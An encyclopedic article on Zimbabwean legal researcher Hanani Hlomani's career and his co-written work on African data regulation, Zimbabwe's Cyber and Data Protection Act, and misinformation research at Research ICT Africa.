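# Hanani Hlomani: legal training and research career at Research ICT Africa

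## Legal education and posts held

Hanani Hlomani is a Zimbabwean lawyer and researcher who works on the regulation of data and digital technology in Africa. He trained in South Africa, first at the University of Fort Hare and then at the University of Cape Town (UCT), where he specialised in intellectual property law. He later became a research fellow at Research ICT Africa (RIA), a Cape Town think tank that studies digital policy, regulation and inequality in Africa. His publications, most of them co-written, deal mainly with data governance (the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, use, share and move data) and information disorder (misinformation, disinformation and related harms to public debate).

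Public information about Hlomani's career comes from short biographical notes by his university, his employer, a scholarship foundation and a publisher. Some notes are undated and few overlap, so for several steps in his career, the best available date is one by which he had already taken them.

### Degrees and awards

Hlomani was born in Bulawayo and took his Bachelor of Laws (LLB) at Fort Hare, in South Africa's Eastern Cape province, according to *Hanani Hlomani*, the Mandela Rhodes Foundation's profile of him as a 2019 scholar. Research ICT Africa adds, in an undated profile, that he earned the degree cum laude. Neither profile gives the year, but he must have finished by 2019, when he was a master's candidate in Cape Town.

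Much of his reputation as a student came from mooting, in which law students argue an invented case before judges. He helped to found Fort Hare's Moot Court Society and was a champion of the Kate O'Regan moot court competition in 2018. That year he also received the Dean of Research's exceptional achievement award for his contribution to mooting at the university. The Mandela Rhodes Foundation also credits him with helping to start two other student societies, one for competition and trade law and one for science and justice, as well as a network for entrepreneurs in the Eastern Cape. He was projects officer of the student entrepreneurship society ENACTUS for two years.

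Hlomani received a Mandela Rhodes Scholarship in 2019 and held it while he studied for a Master of Laws (LLM) in intellectual property at UCT. The scholarship funds postgraduate study in South Africa for young Africans and includes a leadership programme. At the time, he said he wanted to become an intellectual property lawyer and trade specialist, and the foundation traced both interests to his years at Fort Hare. Its profile of him does not mention data or digital policy.

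The year Hlomani completed his LLM is not public, but he had it by January 2023, when *Information Disorders in Africa*, an annotated bibliography (Timcke, Orembo and Hlomani, 2023), listed "LLM, Cape Town" after his name. He had begun a doctorate by December 2022, when a research chair in the University of Cape Town's law faculty listed him in its *Newsletter* (University of Cape Town, 2022) as a doctoral researcher working on data governance and its regulation. His degree is a PhD in commercial law, but that name indicates little about a thesis's topic, since the chair belongs to the Department of Commercial Law and its students can register for the same degree with theses on intellectual property.

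### Work in legal practice and legal information

According to his Research ICT Africa profile, the only source that names his legal posts, Hlomani had earlier worked as a research assistant and a law reporter. His employers included the African Legal Information Institute, which publishes African legislation and court judgments online for free, and the Democratic Governance and Rights Unit, a research unit at UCT that studies courts and government accountability. A law reporter selects new judgments that matter as precedent and summarises what the court decided and why. It is unclear when he held these jobs and which he did for which organisation. He may also have had other employers, since the profile lists these two only as examples.

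At AfriConsultFirm he was an associate, mostly advising on commercial, entertainment and intellectual property law. Of his known posts, this one is closest to the career he had in mind in 2019. He held it when RIA published the profile, so at least for a time he combined legal advice with policy research. None of his biographical notes mentions admission to practise as an attorney or advocate. He may have been admitted, but "lawyer" is safest here in the broad sense of someone with legal training who gives legal advice.

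### From intellectual property to digital policy

Hlomani had planned to specialise in trade and intellectual property, and he has not explained in any of these notes how he came to study data law. In October 2021 he was writing a study of African data regulation with Caroline Ncube, the professor who holds the UCT research chair. A policy brief based on the study came out in 2022 through the African Economic Research Consortium, a research network that had a wider project on data governance and policymaking. Before January 2023 he also worked on a report about information disorder in the Global South, funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC).

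His first traceable work for RIA dates from the same period. The University of Cape Town's list of his 2022 output includes "More Clouds over Africa", a blog post on RIA's website with the date 29 October 2022 in its web address. The list also includes a piece on what governments can do about information disorder, written with K. Shilongo and A. Sey, and a report on a series of workshops about African data, written with Alison Gillwald, Andrew Rens and D.P. Zongwe. His association with RIA therefore began at least some months before the January 2023 bibliography. These items don't establish when he started a job there, because think tanks also publish outside contributors.

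One event he attended that year was about licensing the patents essential to 5G networks, a fairly traditional area of intellectual property law. Others covered radio spectrum, digital inclusion, competition law for large technology companies, the design of data governance institutions, and the treatment of artificial intelligence in trade agreements. He may have been moving gradually from one field to the other, but conference attendance is weak evidence of intention, and some of these subjects were already close to the trade law that had interested him as a student.

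Hlomani continued to work on copyright. *IP Chair 3rd Quarter Update 2023* (Gotora, 2023) reports that on 21 September 2023 he spoke at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, on whether copyright should protect works generated by AI. He argued against protection, saying that copyright exists to reward human creativity and that extending it to machine output would undermine that principle. He also discussed existing copyright problems that affect creative work in Southern Africa, and called for further dialogue.

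According to the University of Cape Town's *Newsletter* (2023), he also taught cyberlaw that year as a sessional lecturer, hired for a particular course or term, and gave guest lectures on intellectual property and data. With Rens and Samantha Msipa, he wrote a brief for RIA on clarifying copyright law so that researchers in Africa can do AI research. He published opinion pieces on AI and copyright and on AI regulation in South Africa, and wrote posts for RIA on electoral law and paid verification on Twitter/X.

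### Research ICT Africa and his titles there

Research ICT Africa (RIA) has worked on digital policy for about two decades. Its stated purpose is to build a body of African evidence for governments and regulators to use, in support of what it calls digital equality and data justice. It conducts surveys, such as the After Access surveys of 2018 and 2022, which covered working conditions on online labour platforms. It also advises policymakers, and prepared a submission for the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations initiative on the governance of digital technology. RIA first published a discussion paper, then invited written comments and held a public webinar before revising the text. The submission's central argument concerns a "digital inequality paradox", in which inequality can grow as more people get online, because the gap widens between those with the money and skills to use the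 internet productively and those who can barely afford a poor connection. The submission also makes recommendations on prices, trade, tax, data governance, disinformation and AI. The donors RIA thanked at the time were the IDRC, the Swedish aid agency SIDA, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and the German development agency GIZ, though it said the views were its own. Hlomani was not among the people who prepared the submission, although several of his co-authors were.

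His title at RIA differs between sources. In their January 2023 bibliography, Timcke and colleagues described him as "a legal researcher and consultant at RIA". His undated Research ICT Africa profile lists him as a Research Fellow, as does *Hanani Hlomani*, an undated contributor page on the technology policy website Tech Policy Press, which also says he works on data regulation and information disorders. The difference is probably more than loose wording, because the author biographies in the January 2023 bibliography list Liz Orembo as a Research Fellow but not Hlomani. RIA was evidently using the title then and did not apply it to him. This suggests that he began as a consultant and later became a fellow, but because the two profiles are undated, the reverse order is possible.

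The table lists dated and undated entries together. "By" before a date means he had reached that stage by then, possibly earlier.

| Date | Degree, award or post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | LLB (cum laude), University of Fort Hare | Research ICT Africa; Mandela Rhodes Foundation |
| 2018 | Kate O'Regan moot court title; Dean of Research's exceptional achievement award | Mandela Rhodes Foundation |
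| 2019 | Mandela Rhodes Scholarship; LLM candidate in intellectual property law, UCT | Mandela Rhodes Foundation |
| Undated | Research assistant and law reporter, African Legal Information Institute and Democratic Governance and Rights Unit | Research ICT Africa |
| Undated | Associate, AfriConsultFirm | Research ICT Africa |
| By December 2022 | Doctoral researcher on data governance, UCT | University of Cape Town |
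| By January 2023 | LLM complete; legal researcher and consultant, RIA | Timcke and colleagues |
| 2023 | Sessional lecturer in cyberlaw | University of Cape Town |
| Undated | Research Fellow, RIA | Research ICT Africa; Tech Policy Press |

### Collaborators

Caroline Ncube is the senior figure on the university side. She has held a research chair in intellectual property, innovation and development since 2019 under a South African government programme, which renewed it at a higher tier for 2024 to 2028. On her website, Ncube says her main interest is how African states can adjust intellectual property law and policy to serve their social and economic goals. She has degrees from the University of Zimbabwe, Cambridge and the University of Cape Town (UCT), and has advised the African Union and WIPO, among others. She also sits on an advisory council of the African Continental Free Trade Area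 (AfCFTA), an agreement to create one African market. She has co-written work on data regulation with Hlomani, and UCT listed him among the doctoral researchers she supervises or co-supervises.

Hlomani's closest collaborators at RIA came from outside law. Scott Timcke is a political economist with a doctorate from Simon Fraser University in Canada, and in January 2023 he led RIA's projects on information disorders and on AI risk and cybersecurity. Liz Orembo, a Research Fellow, works on technology and public policy, and her earlier subjects included internet access, the inclusion of women and national cybersecurity capacity. Both wrote the 2023 bibliography with Hlomani. Timcke and colleagues thanked Zara Schroeder and two others for editorial support on it. Hlomani has also worked with Mark Gaffley and Theresa Schültken.

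### The doctorate and the years after 2023

Hlomani was still a doctoral researcher in December 2023, according to a University of Cape Town newsletter that congratulated the chair's three PhD graduates of that year, Carolina Harbs, Lineekela Ihuhua and Victor Nzomo. His name is also missing from later lists of graduates. The university's *3rd Quarter Update 2024* (2024) names Ntando Sindane and Robin Cupido as the new doctors of that September. Its *1st Quarter Update 2025* (2025) lists only Ghati Nyehita, and its *SARChI Intellectual Property, Innovation and Development Newsletter* (2025) adds only Philda Maiga for the whole year. The law faculty's most recent list is in *Graduation Ceremony* (2026), the university's programme for 28 March 2026, which lists doctoral graduates alphabetically and has no one between Shaun Barns and Judith Kadege.

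Going by these lists, he had probably not graduated by the end of March 2026, but this is not certain because none of them covers the ceremonies in the first half of 2024. Such a long candidacy would not be unusual at the faculty. Kadege, whom Ncube supervised, started in 2020, and others who graduated on the same day started in 2019 or earlier.

It is harder to tell whether he is still working on the thesis. The University of Cape Town's 2025 list of the chair's team omits him, but it also omits Tendai Mikioni and Nokwanda Zondi, who had both begun doctorates under Ncube early that year. The list evidently did not include all her students, so his absence may not mean that he had moved on. No dated source records a new post or fellowship for Hlomani between 2024 and 2026, and none records his departure from RIA.

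## Studies of data law in Africa and Zimbabwe

Hlomani's two main publications on data law are a study of African regulation, written with Caroline Ncube, and a short brief on Zimbabwe, written with Scott Timcke. Hlomani and Ncube criticise African governments for regulating personal data but neglecting almost everything else. In the brief, Hlomani and Timcke object that Zimbabwe treats data protection as a branch of state security.

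### The study with Ncube

The African Economic Research Consortium published the study first as a policy brief, Ncube and Hlomani's *Data Regulation in Africa* (2022), and then as a working paper, Hlomani and Ncube's *Data Regulation in Africa* (2023). A lightly updated version, credited to Hlomani and Ncube in that order, is chapter 5 of the open-access book *Data Governance and Policy in Africa* (Ndemo, Ndung'u and colleagues, 2023). The study mostly describes African law as it stood in October 2021.

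Hlomani and Ncube distinguish personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable living person, from non-personal data, which identifies nobody. Non-personal data includes weather records, share prices and properly anonymised personal data. When they wrote, about 24 of Africa's 55 countries had some form of data protection rule, and more have legislated since, including Zimbabwe, whose act became law in December 2021. They attribute the earlier rules largely to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 law on personal data, which also governs transfers abroad. Few of those rules considered non-personal data. Hlomani and Ncube think this matters because data without its own rules can end up under restrictions meant for personal data.

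The Breyer case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016, shows how easily that can happen. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to government websites logging visitors' internet addresses. An internet provider assigns each customer's connection a number as its address, often a new one each time. The website's log shows only that some connection opened a page at a certain time, but the provider knows which customer had the number at that moment. The court held that the address is personal data in the website operator's hands if the operator can lawfully obtain the provider's record, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack, and so identify the customer.

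Hlomani and Ncube read the ruling broadly. On their account, any information is personal if it can identify someone when combined with what a third party knows, so much apparently harmless data could become personal. The court's test was somewhat narrower and covers fewer datasets. It asked whether the operator had means of identification that it was reasonably likely to use, and it excluded cases where identification would be illegal or take disproportionate effort. The case also raises a problem for the study's proposal, because the same number can be personal for one holder and not for another. A law with separate rules for each category would need a way to decide which rules apply, perhaps every time the data changes hands.

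### Localisation and small firms

Data localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data inside the country it comes from. A company that operates in several countries with such laws may have to pay for storage in each, and it loses access to cheaper or better services elsewhere. A bank or telecoms operator can probably absorb the expense, but Hlomani and Ncube argue that it is a serious obstacle for start-ups and other small firms trying to enter new markets and develop new products.

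The book chapter surveys nine countries, whose rules vary a good deal. Rwanda's telecoms regulator fined the operator MTN US$8.5 million in 2017 for keeping Rwandan customers' data in Uganda. Nigeria's central bank introduced a rule in 2011 requiring domestic card payments to pass through a local switch. Kenya dropped explicit localisation from its 2019 act, but draft regulations of 2021 brought some of it back by requiring a server in Kenya for data processing that serves a public good. South Africa's data protection act sets conditions on transfers abroad, such as consent or comparable protection at the destination, but has no outright localisation rule. Hlomani and Ncube worry that officials could apply these conditions as localisation in practice.

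Governments usually defend such laws on security grounds, which Hlomani and Ncube call a fallacy. They argue that data security depends much more on encryption and on control over who can enter the system or the building than on the country where the server is. They add that large cloud providers can afford better protection than many African organisations. This is a good answer to the security argument, but some governments in their survey had other aims that better encryption would not serve. Senegal's president hoped to strengthen digital sovereignty by bringing government data home in 2021, and Egypt's communications minister linked his country's law to building up a local data-centre industry.

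The study compares legal texts and does not measure the cost of localisation. The figures it quotes describe what data could do in general (real-time traffic navigation, for example, might save up to €20 billion in labour costs), not the effect of any African law. Africa Digital Rights Hub shares the concern about small firms. Its *African Continental Free Trade Area Report* (2024) also identifies localisation and conflicting national laws as barriers, and adds that the technical language of data protection puts most small businesses off.

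### The European model

Hlomani and Ncube use the EU as their benchmark because it has rules for both personal and non-personal data. The GDPR lets personal data move within the EU, subject to safeguards, but does not cover anonymous information. In 2018 the EU filled that gap with a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data. Organisations can store and process such data anywhere in the EU, and public authorities keep their access to data held in another member state, which removes a common reason for localisation. The regulation also promotes codes of conduct to help business customers switch cloud providers. Businesses must still meet their existing security requirements when they move data across a border.

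They draw three lessons from this:

- Personal data is not the only kind that has value or needs regulation.
- Data produces value only when it can move.
- Several laws under one strategy are better than a single large one, because legislators can amend each part without disturbing the rest.

They cite the many countries that have borrowed from EU law as a sign that the approach works. This is good evidence of the EU's influence, but it does little to show that borrowing its rules has benefited anyone.

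The EU is also an awkward standard for comparison because its institutions can pass laws that bind every member state, and it has a court to enforce them. The African Union (AU) works mainly through treaties, which each state may ratify or ignore, and some regional bodies can only make recommendations. The chapter gives the example of the Economic Community of Central African States, which has no binding community law. It adopted a model law in 2016, and only three of its ten members had a national privacy law.

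The Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, came into force only in 2023, after Mauritania ratified it. The working paper published that February still describes it as not in force. The convention's principles for handling personal data include consent, a defined purpose, accuracy and confidentiality. It gives people the right to see and correct data about themselves and to object to its use. States must also criminalise attacks on computer systems and protect critical infrastructure. Hlomani and Ncube regard these rules as a baseline. They want further protection for non-personal data, because the privacy rules cover only personal data and the security rules concentrate on vital national systems.

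### Open data and the recommendations

Hlomani and Ncube also recommend open data standards, which are shared formats for publishing and reusing data, because the free movement of data is of limited use if recipients can't read it. Their example is the General Transit Feed Specification, which Google developed. Transport agencies use it to publish their timetables and routes in a form that any journey-planning app can read. They point out that governments have tended to tell organisations what to publish but not how, which has produced plenty of data that is hard to combine. Common standards also help new companies compete, since these companies no longer depend on a format that a dominant company controls.

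They also recommend competent data protection authorities, agreements between states to investigate breaches across borders, and training for the officials involved. Under what they call "data specificity", each country would state which kinds of data may leave and which may not, so that a restriction meant for health records, for example, does not also apply to crop prices.

### Continental rules since the study

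The African Union endorsed its Data Policy Framework in February 2022, the same month Ncube and Hlomani's policy brief came out. The framework gives member states guidance on how to let data circulate across the continent while protecting rights, and it treats the distinction between personal and non-personal data as primary. RIA provided technical support. Hlomani's biographical note in Ndemo and colleagues' book mentions experience with the framework project but does not describe his role. His chapter and the framework share some ideas and phrases, including "data specificity" and a call for an unambiguous legal approach with "protection and obligations across the continent". Both texts were in preparation at about the same time, so the overlap suggests a common origin or some borrowing, but it does not show which text borrowed from the other.

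The larger change came from the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), whose e-commerce negotiations Hlomani and Ncube had hoped would settle common principles for data. The negotiations produced a Digital Trade Protocol, which the AU's Assembly adopted in February 2024, and eight annexes followed a year later (Chitongo 2026, *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*). The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires states to allow transfers of data, including personal data, for digital trade. It also bars them from making companies from other member states use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. States may depart from either rule for a legitimate public policy objective or an essential security interest, provided the restriction is not arbitrary, is not disguised protectionism and is no greater than necessary.

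This is close to the study's recommendation on localisation. The data transfer annex in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025) also requires states to have an authority that enforces data protection law, and it provides for mutual legal assistance. Its article on open data standards repeats a recommendation of the Data Policy Framework almost word for word.

The annex treats non-personal data less well. It defines this data separately and sets detailed protection standards only for personal data, but several of its transfer rules apply to both alike. A state may restrict transfers of any data to a country that lacks an adequate law on personal data. A government could therefore block transfers of soil measurements or machine readings because the receiving country does not properly protect names and addresses. It would still have to limit the restriction to what was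 necessary, but Hlomani and Ncube had warned about this kind of spillover. The annex also excludes most data that governments hold, so a policy like Senegal's would be largely unaffected.

These rules do not appear to bind anyone yet. The Protocol needs 22 ratifications, and in early December 2026 the AU's public treaty register gave no date of entry into force, according to Chitongo. In July, the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) listed faster ratification as its first demand. In September, Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reported that the organisation was still seeking the first ratifications of its key protocols. Once the Protocol is in force, states will have five years to bring their laws into line.

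African laws may not need to become as similar as Hlomani and Ncube suggest. In *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa*, Abdulquadir (2026) compared Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa with the AfCFTA rules and found that the differences came mainly from institutional capacity, regulatory method and the order of implementation, with few deep legal conflicts. If that holds elsewhere, compatible laws may be enough, and they are probably easier to achieve than uniform ones.

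Others object to free movement itself. In a critique published by Global Africa Network (2025), a business chamber calls the Protocol's approach to data inequitable and warns that African countries could remain dependent on foreign technology. This objection partly applies to Hlomani and Ncube, because their argument relies on large cloud providers to improve security, and the largest are not African. They say that a comprehensive regime should provide for data sovereignty, but they discuss it much less than the benefits of open borders.

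Hlomani has also worked on regional data rules. The same biographical note lists a project on a model law for the digital economy in the Southern African Development Community (SADC). According to Nanfuka's *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, SADC was developing a regional data governance framework in 2025. It is unclear whether the project is connected to this framework.

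### The brief on Zimbabwe

In *Data governance in Zimbabwe*, a policy brief for RIA, Hlomani and Timcke (2023) examined how Hlomani's home country regulates data. They focused mainly on the Cyber and Data Protection Act, which became law on 3 December 2021, according to *The Cyber and Data Protection Act of Zimbabwe* (Mutiro and Saki, 2024).

The act covers electronic data in general and gives extra protection to information about identifiable people. It also added new computer crimes to the criminal code. Veritas, a group that monitors Zimbabwean legislation, explained in *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (The Zimbabwean, 2026) that any organisation that keeps data on a computer must comply, because "processing" includes merely holding data. It adds that a club or charity with a list of members' names and addresses takes on especially heavy duties. The act created a Data Protection Authority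 and a Cyber Security Centre to oversee these rules. Both are within the telecoms regulator, POTRAZ, which is part of a government ministry, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies*.

The government says the act is meant to increase cyber security so that people have "confidence and trust" in using technology. Gift Machengete, the head of POTRAZ, described it in The Chronicle's *Cyber security/data privacy risks* as a bold response to online threats that would also support digital business. This case is reasonable, since someone who expects criminals to steal their bank details has good reason to stay offline.

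Hlomani and Timcke share the aim but doubt that this law can achieve it. They are uneasy that it combines cybersecurity with data protection, although the Malabo Convention does the same and Hlomani had written with Ncube that a good framework should include both. The difference seems to be in what "security" means. In the brief's key points, as published by Research ICT Africa, they object to linking cybersecurity with national security. Protecting a patient's records from thieves is in the patient's interest, but protecting the state can mean watching the patient, and a regulator inside government that is responsible for both will struggle to reassure people.

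Zimbabwe's history gives this worry some weight. Hlomani and Timcke refer to older concerns that the authorities could use such laws to restrict civil rights online, and Paradigm Initiative's *Zimbabwe Londa 2022* (2023) noted that the country already had a poor record of internet disruptions. When the law was still a bill, MISA Zimbabwe's *Cybersecurity and Data Protection Bill entrenches surveillance* (2020) objected that POTRAZ would do the work of potentially three bodies. It also recalled remarks at a military academy in Gweru that the army would soon monitor private communications to "guard against subversion". The disagreement with the government is partly about whether Zimbabweans hold back online mainly from fear of fraud or fear of the state.

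The brief proposes that data policy start from everyday problems, such as the price of a connection and the misuse of people's data, and not rely on assumptions drawn from state security. It calls for clearer law, wider infrastructure and reliable, affordable access, so that Zimbabweans can sell goods and services online. Hlomani and Timcke also argue that restricting information reduces digital business now and, as a result, tax revenue later.

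Mobile operators in Zimbabwe raised prices repeatedly after 2020, including in April 2023, according to Freedom House. TimesLIVE's *Zimbabwe's surging internet costs wreak havoc on small businesses* (2024) reported that data cost far more there than in South Africa (an average of $1.81 per gigabyte) or Malawi ($0.38), although exchange rates complicate the comparison. Hlomani and Timcke accept that economic instability is the main limit on Zimbabwe's digital growth and claim only that "mild targeted reform" could ease the other limits. That seems fair. A better data law will not stop inflation, but the government could, for example, cut the sector's high taxes, which Freedom House says operators pass on to customers.

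Later criticism repeats many of the same points. allAfrica reported in August 2024 that a policy brief from the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) found no independent data protection authority, inadequate rules for transferring data abroad and a "draconian" surveillance regime. In The Zimbabwean's *Lawmaking as a 'box-ticking exercise'* (2025), a doctoral researcher who interviewed 26 people about how the act was made described the process as box-ticking. Veritas thinks the act has a laudable objective but goes too far in pursuing it and uses broad, often vague terms.

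POTRAZ has begun to enforce the act more actively. It announced mandatory inspections from 1 September 2026, starting with organisations that hold large amounts of data or sensitive data, such as banks and healthcare providers, according to Telecompaper's *Potraz begins mandatory data protection inspections across Zimbabwe*. Veritas's complaint, like much of Hlomani and Timcke's, is about the powers the law grants. In the version of its bulletin that NewsDay published as *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2026), Veritas said it was not accusing the regulator of acting oppressively.

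## Team research on misinformation and AI

The brief on Zimbabwe was also an output of a larger project, "Resisting Information Disorder in the Global South", which Canada's IDRC funded and Herman Wasserman of Stellenbosch University led. The project covered sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Asia and Latin America, and RIA coordinated the sub-Saharan part from November 2022. The earlier IDRC-funded study, on which Hlomani also worked, had mapped the organisations that counter misinformation in these regions. These organisations increasingly connected false information with other problems, such as limits on free expression and poor access to digital platforms.

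Between January and April 2023 Hlomani co-wrote an annotated bibliography, a policy brief and a mid-year report for the project. They mostly review other people's research and news reporting. Timcke alone signed the bibliography's introduction. It is unclear who wrote the other parts, so the team's arguments may not all be Hlomani's own.

### The annotated bibliography

The January 2023 bibliography by Timcke and colleagues summarises more than 50 academic studies. The team selected them using two questions: how digital technologies are involved in social change, and what "points of leverage" people could use to make society more egalitarian. The second question assumes a political goal, which matters for how the team later defined its subject.

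They favoured peer-reviewed journal articles from the social sciences, law and cultural studies, and for practical reasons began with work in English. Timcke admits in the introduction that this leaves out African scholarship in French, Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic. The collection also concentrates on Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe. He attributes this to academic publishing, where countries get studied more if their scholars have links abroad and journals to publish in, and well-documented places then attract further attention. He calls the bibliography a "living document" that the team might extend.

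Several of the studies cast doubt on how much harm misinformation does. P. Mutahi found little evidence that fake news changed how Kenyans voted in 2017. J. S. Wahutu argued that there is little evidence of a fake news menace in Africa, and that much of the alarm is a projection of American and European troubles. The compilers pointed out that K. L. Ngange and M. S. Mokondo gave no figures when they wrote that social media was "awash" with falsehoods during Cameroon's 2017 crisis.

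### The policy brief for UNESCO

Hlomani, Orembo, Schroeder, Schültken and Timcke wrote Research ICT Africa's *Policy Reinforcements to Counter Information Disorders in the African Context* (2023) for UNESCO's Internet for Trust conference. The names are listed alphabetically, so Hlomani's being first is not evidence that he led the work.

Hlomani and his co-authors argue that researchers should study African information systems on their own terms. Theories of fake news come mainly from the United States and Europe, and may not explain why people elsewhere believe or share a story. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, false claims that begin online also spread by word of mouth, so a remedy limited to social media will miss many of the people who hear them. The brief also cites a study of five African countries in which people shared information partly as "social currency", to feel connected and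 informed, a motive that correcting the facts does little to address.

The Sahel is probably the clearest case for their approach. In a study included in the bibliography, M. Kirwin, L. Ouedraogo and J. Warner found that news stories there often blame misfortunes on France, the former colonial power. Checking each story separately could show that it was false without explaining why the next one would be popular. The bibliography's language rule is a handicap here, since much of the local scholarship is likely to be in French.

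The brief also suggests that studying a place on its own terms may mean "engaging with, rather than denouncing, authoritarian regimes", a phrase from the media scholar I. Gagliardone. This is sensible advice for understanding how a ministry makes decisions. But it is harder to reconcile with RIA's declared duty to promote democratic self-determination, and the brief does not discuss where engagement should stop.

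### Information vacuums and internet shutdowns

The brief's main causal claim is that misinformation spreads in information vacuums, when people badly want to know something, such as who is winning an election, but officials stay silent. Rumours then take the place of news. High stakes make this worse because they give political parties more reason to pay for misleading campaigns online.

Two studies in the bibliography both support and complicate the claim. L. Ncube (not Caroline Ncube) found that fake news thrived around Zimbabwe's 2018 election, when the national broadcaster was slow to release information about the process. There was a similar gap before the 2008 election results, and according to D. Moyo, citizens used blogs and text messages to report on the vote themselves, which deterred the state from interfering. When official information is missing, people look for it elsewhere,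 and what they get depends on who else can supply it.

Governments sometimes create the vacuum deliberately by ordering internet providers to cut the connection. The brief relies on a study by T. Freyburg and L. Garbe of 33 presidential and parliamentary elections in sub-Saharan Africa. They found that in half of the countries that held them, the government ordered a shutdown as people went to vote. The brief gives the study period as 2015 to 2016, but the bibliography gives 2014 to 2016. J. Rydzak, M. Karanja and N. Opiyo report that the governments responsible are overwhelmingly authoritarian or partly so. They trace the first African shutdown to Guinea in 2007 and count 26 countries that had ordered shutdowns by June 2019.

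Freyburg and Garbe found that shutdowns are easier where the state owns most internet providers, since private companies may resist. Hlomani and his co-authors conclude that spreading control of the infrastructure among more owners can soften the effects of shutdowns. This is partial protection at best, since in eSwatini in 2021 the local MTN company and another mobile operator obeyed the monarchy's order to cut access during protests, just as the postal and telecoms corporation did.

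States usually justify shutdowns on security grounds. A study in the bibliography, by J. U. U. Jacob and I. Akpan, provides some evidence against this. In 2013 the Nigerian government switched off mobile networks in the north-east to stop the armed group Boko Haram from organising. The blackout created new grievances and pushed some undecided people towards the rebels, while those with technical skills got round it with Skype and WhatsApp. One case can't settle whether shutdowns ever improve security. But if the vacuum argument is right, they should also be a poor way to fight rumours.

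Courts rarely help in time. According to the brief, national judges may lack independence, witnesses may face intimidation, and rulings come long after the connection is back. Regional courts are an alternative. In 2020, the court of the Economic Community of West African States ruled against Togo on human rights grounds over an internet shutdown, in a case brought by Amnesty International's Togo branch and others. According to the brief, this was the only such ruling by any court in Africa when the brief came out. It set a precedent for later cases, though a judgment after a shutdown does not help the voters who were cut off.

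Their recommendations are for four groups:

- Platforms should base their moderation on international human rights standards, including the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. They should explain how they moderate content in the region, improve their automated tools for African languages, and give researchers more access.
- Governments should publish information of public concern without waiting for requests, and get it to people who are offline. Regional and international bodies should help to monitor elections.
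- The media need freedom and investment, so that African newsrooms can report reliably and quickly.
- Researchers and civil society groups should produce more work on Africa, which judges could use in deciding cases.

Apart from the points about languages, offline access and the African Charter, this advice would suit any region, despite the argument for African terms. The advice to governments is the hardest to put into practice, because it asks for openness from some of the states that cut the internet during elections. Hlomani and his co-authors recognise that these governments see control of information as a means of staying in power, but offer few ways to change that view.

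### The mid-year report

Timcke, Orembo, Hlomani and Schültken (2023) reviewed the project's progress up to 19 April 2023 in *The Materials of Misinformation on the African Continent*, an internal review meant to keep RIA's work on course. Their method, which they call "archival", was to collect academic papers, news reports and publications by campaign groups. They did not count or sample false stories themselves, so the report can show that a problem exists in a country but not how common it is.

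Their main finding is that misinformation grows out of political and economic competition. Where inequality is severe and winning office brings large rewards, politicians can gain by turning ethnic groups against one another. Governments also spread misinformation. Kenya's criminal investigation agency, for example, used pictures from earlier events to discredit protests in 2023. Shortly before the October 2021 coup in Sudan, Facebook closed a network of about 1,000 accounts linked to groups that included the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces.

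Companies also run influence operations for clients. Kenyan politicians used the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and in 2020 an Israeli company used invented online characters in Burkina Faso to discredit major organisations and recruit unsuspecting journalists. Timcke and colleagues conclude that misinformation is partly a by-product of companies trying to make money, and they want the project to prioritise this area. They concede that there is little public information on whether such operations work; the spending shows only that clients hope they do.

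The report gives reasons for caution about remedies. Fact-checking corrects beliefs in some circumstances but not others, and researchers disagree about why. In East Africa it is also mostly in English and favours richer countries and those with freer media. Warnings can also backfire, which is awkward for a project meant partly to draw attention to misinformation. Timcke and colleagues cite a study by T. van der Meer, M. Hameleers and J. Ohme in which articles about the threat of misinformation made people trust accurate news less.

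One of the team's examples shows how hard it is to decide what is false. After Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, a Twitter user claimed that ruling-party thugs were chasing and robbing Igbo people in Lagos. The report treats the claim as false, citing a police officer's denial. But the officer wrote, in a post reproduced in a footnote, that "hoodlums" had tried to enforce the closure of a market after Igbo traders went back on an agreement to stay shut. The police rejected the political explanation but confirmed that some kind of confrontation had occurred. Elsewhere the team warns that governments shape official narratives, so a police statement was weak support for calling the whole story invented.

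### Two definitions of information disorder

In the bibliography's introduction, Timcke defines information disorders as processes in which rapid changes in technology and media let "revanchist forces" (people trying to recover lost power or status) produce online content that holds back democratic change. The mid-year report defines them as "problematically inaccurate information furthering de-democratisation ends".

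The first definition covers online content by a certain kind of political actor. The content need not be false, so accurate but selective propaganda would qualify. The second covers only inaccurate information, but it doesn't restrict who spreads it or how, so it can include a rumour on a bus. The second better suits African conditions as the team describes them, because so much misinformation travels offline.

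But both definitions include a judgement about democracy, which causes two problems. A false claim about a Covid-19 cure is plainly misinformation, and the bibliography includes a study of such claims, but it seems to fall outside both definitions unless it also damages democracy. The definitions also come close to assuming what the project is supposed to investigate, because if information counts as disordered only when it works against democracy, then information disorders harm democracy by definition.

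Timcke and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in the mid-year report. They argue that calling information "problematic" always involves a value judgement, and that researchers who present the subject as neutral are hiding theirs. They therefore state their support for democratic self-determination. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a definition could be free of values, and stating their position helps readers allow for their politics.

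It is less useful to someone who has to apply the definition. In Uganda's 2021 election, the main candidates' teams all passed off old pictures as new. An analyst who regards the opposition as the democratic side might count only the government's pictures, and a government supporter could count only the opposition's. The brief warns that states exploit vague terms to criminalise dissent. It would be safer to establish whether a claim is false before asking, as a separate question, how it affects democracy.

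### Deceptive design and the two interviews

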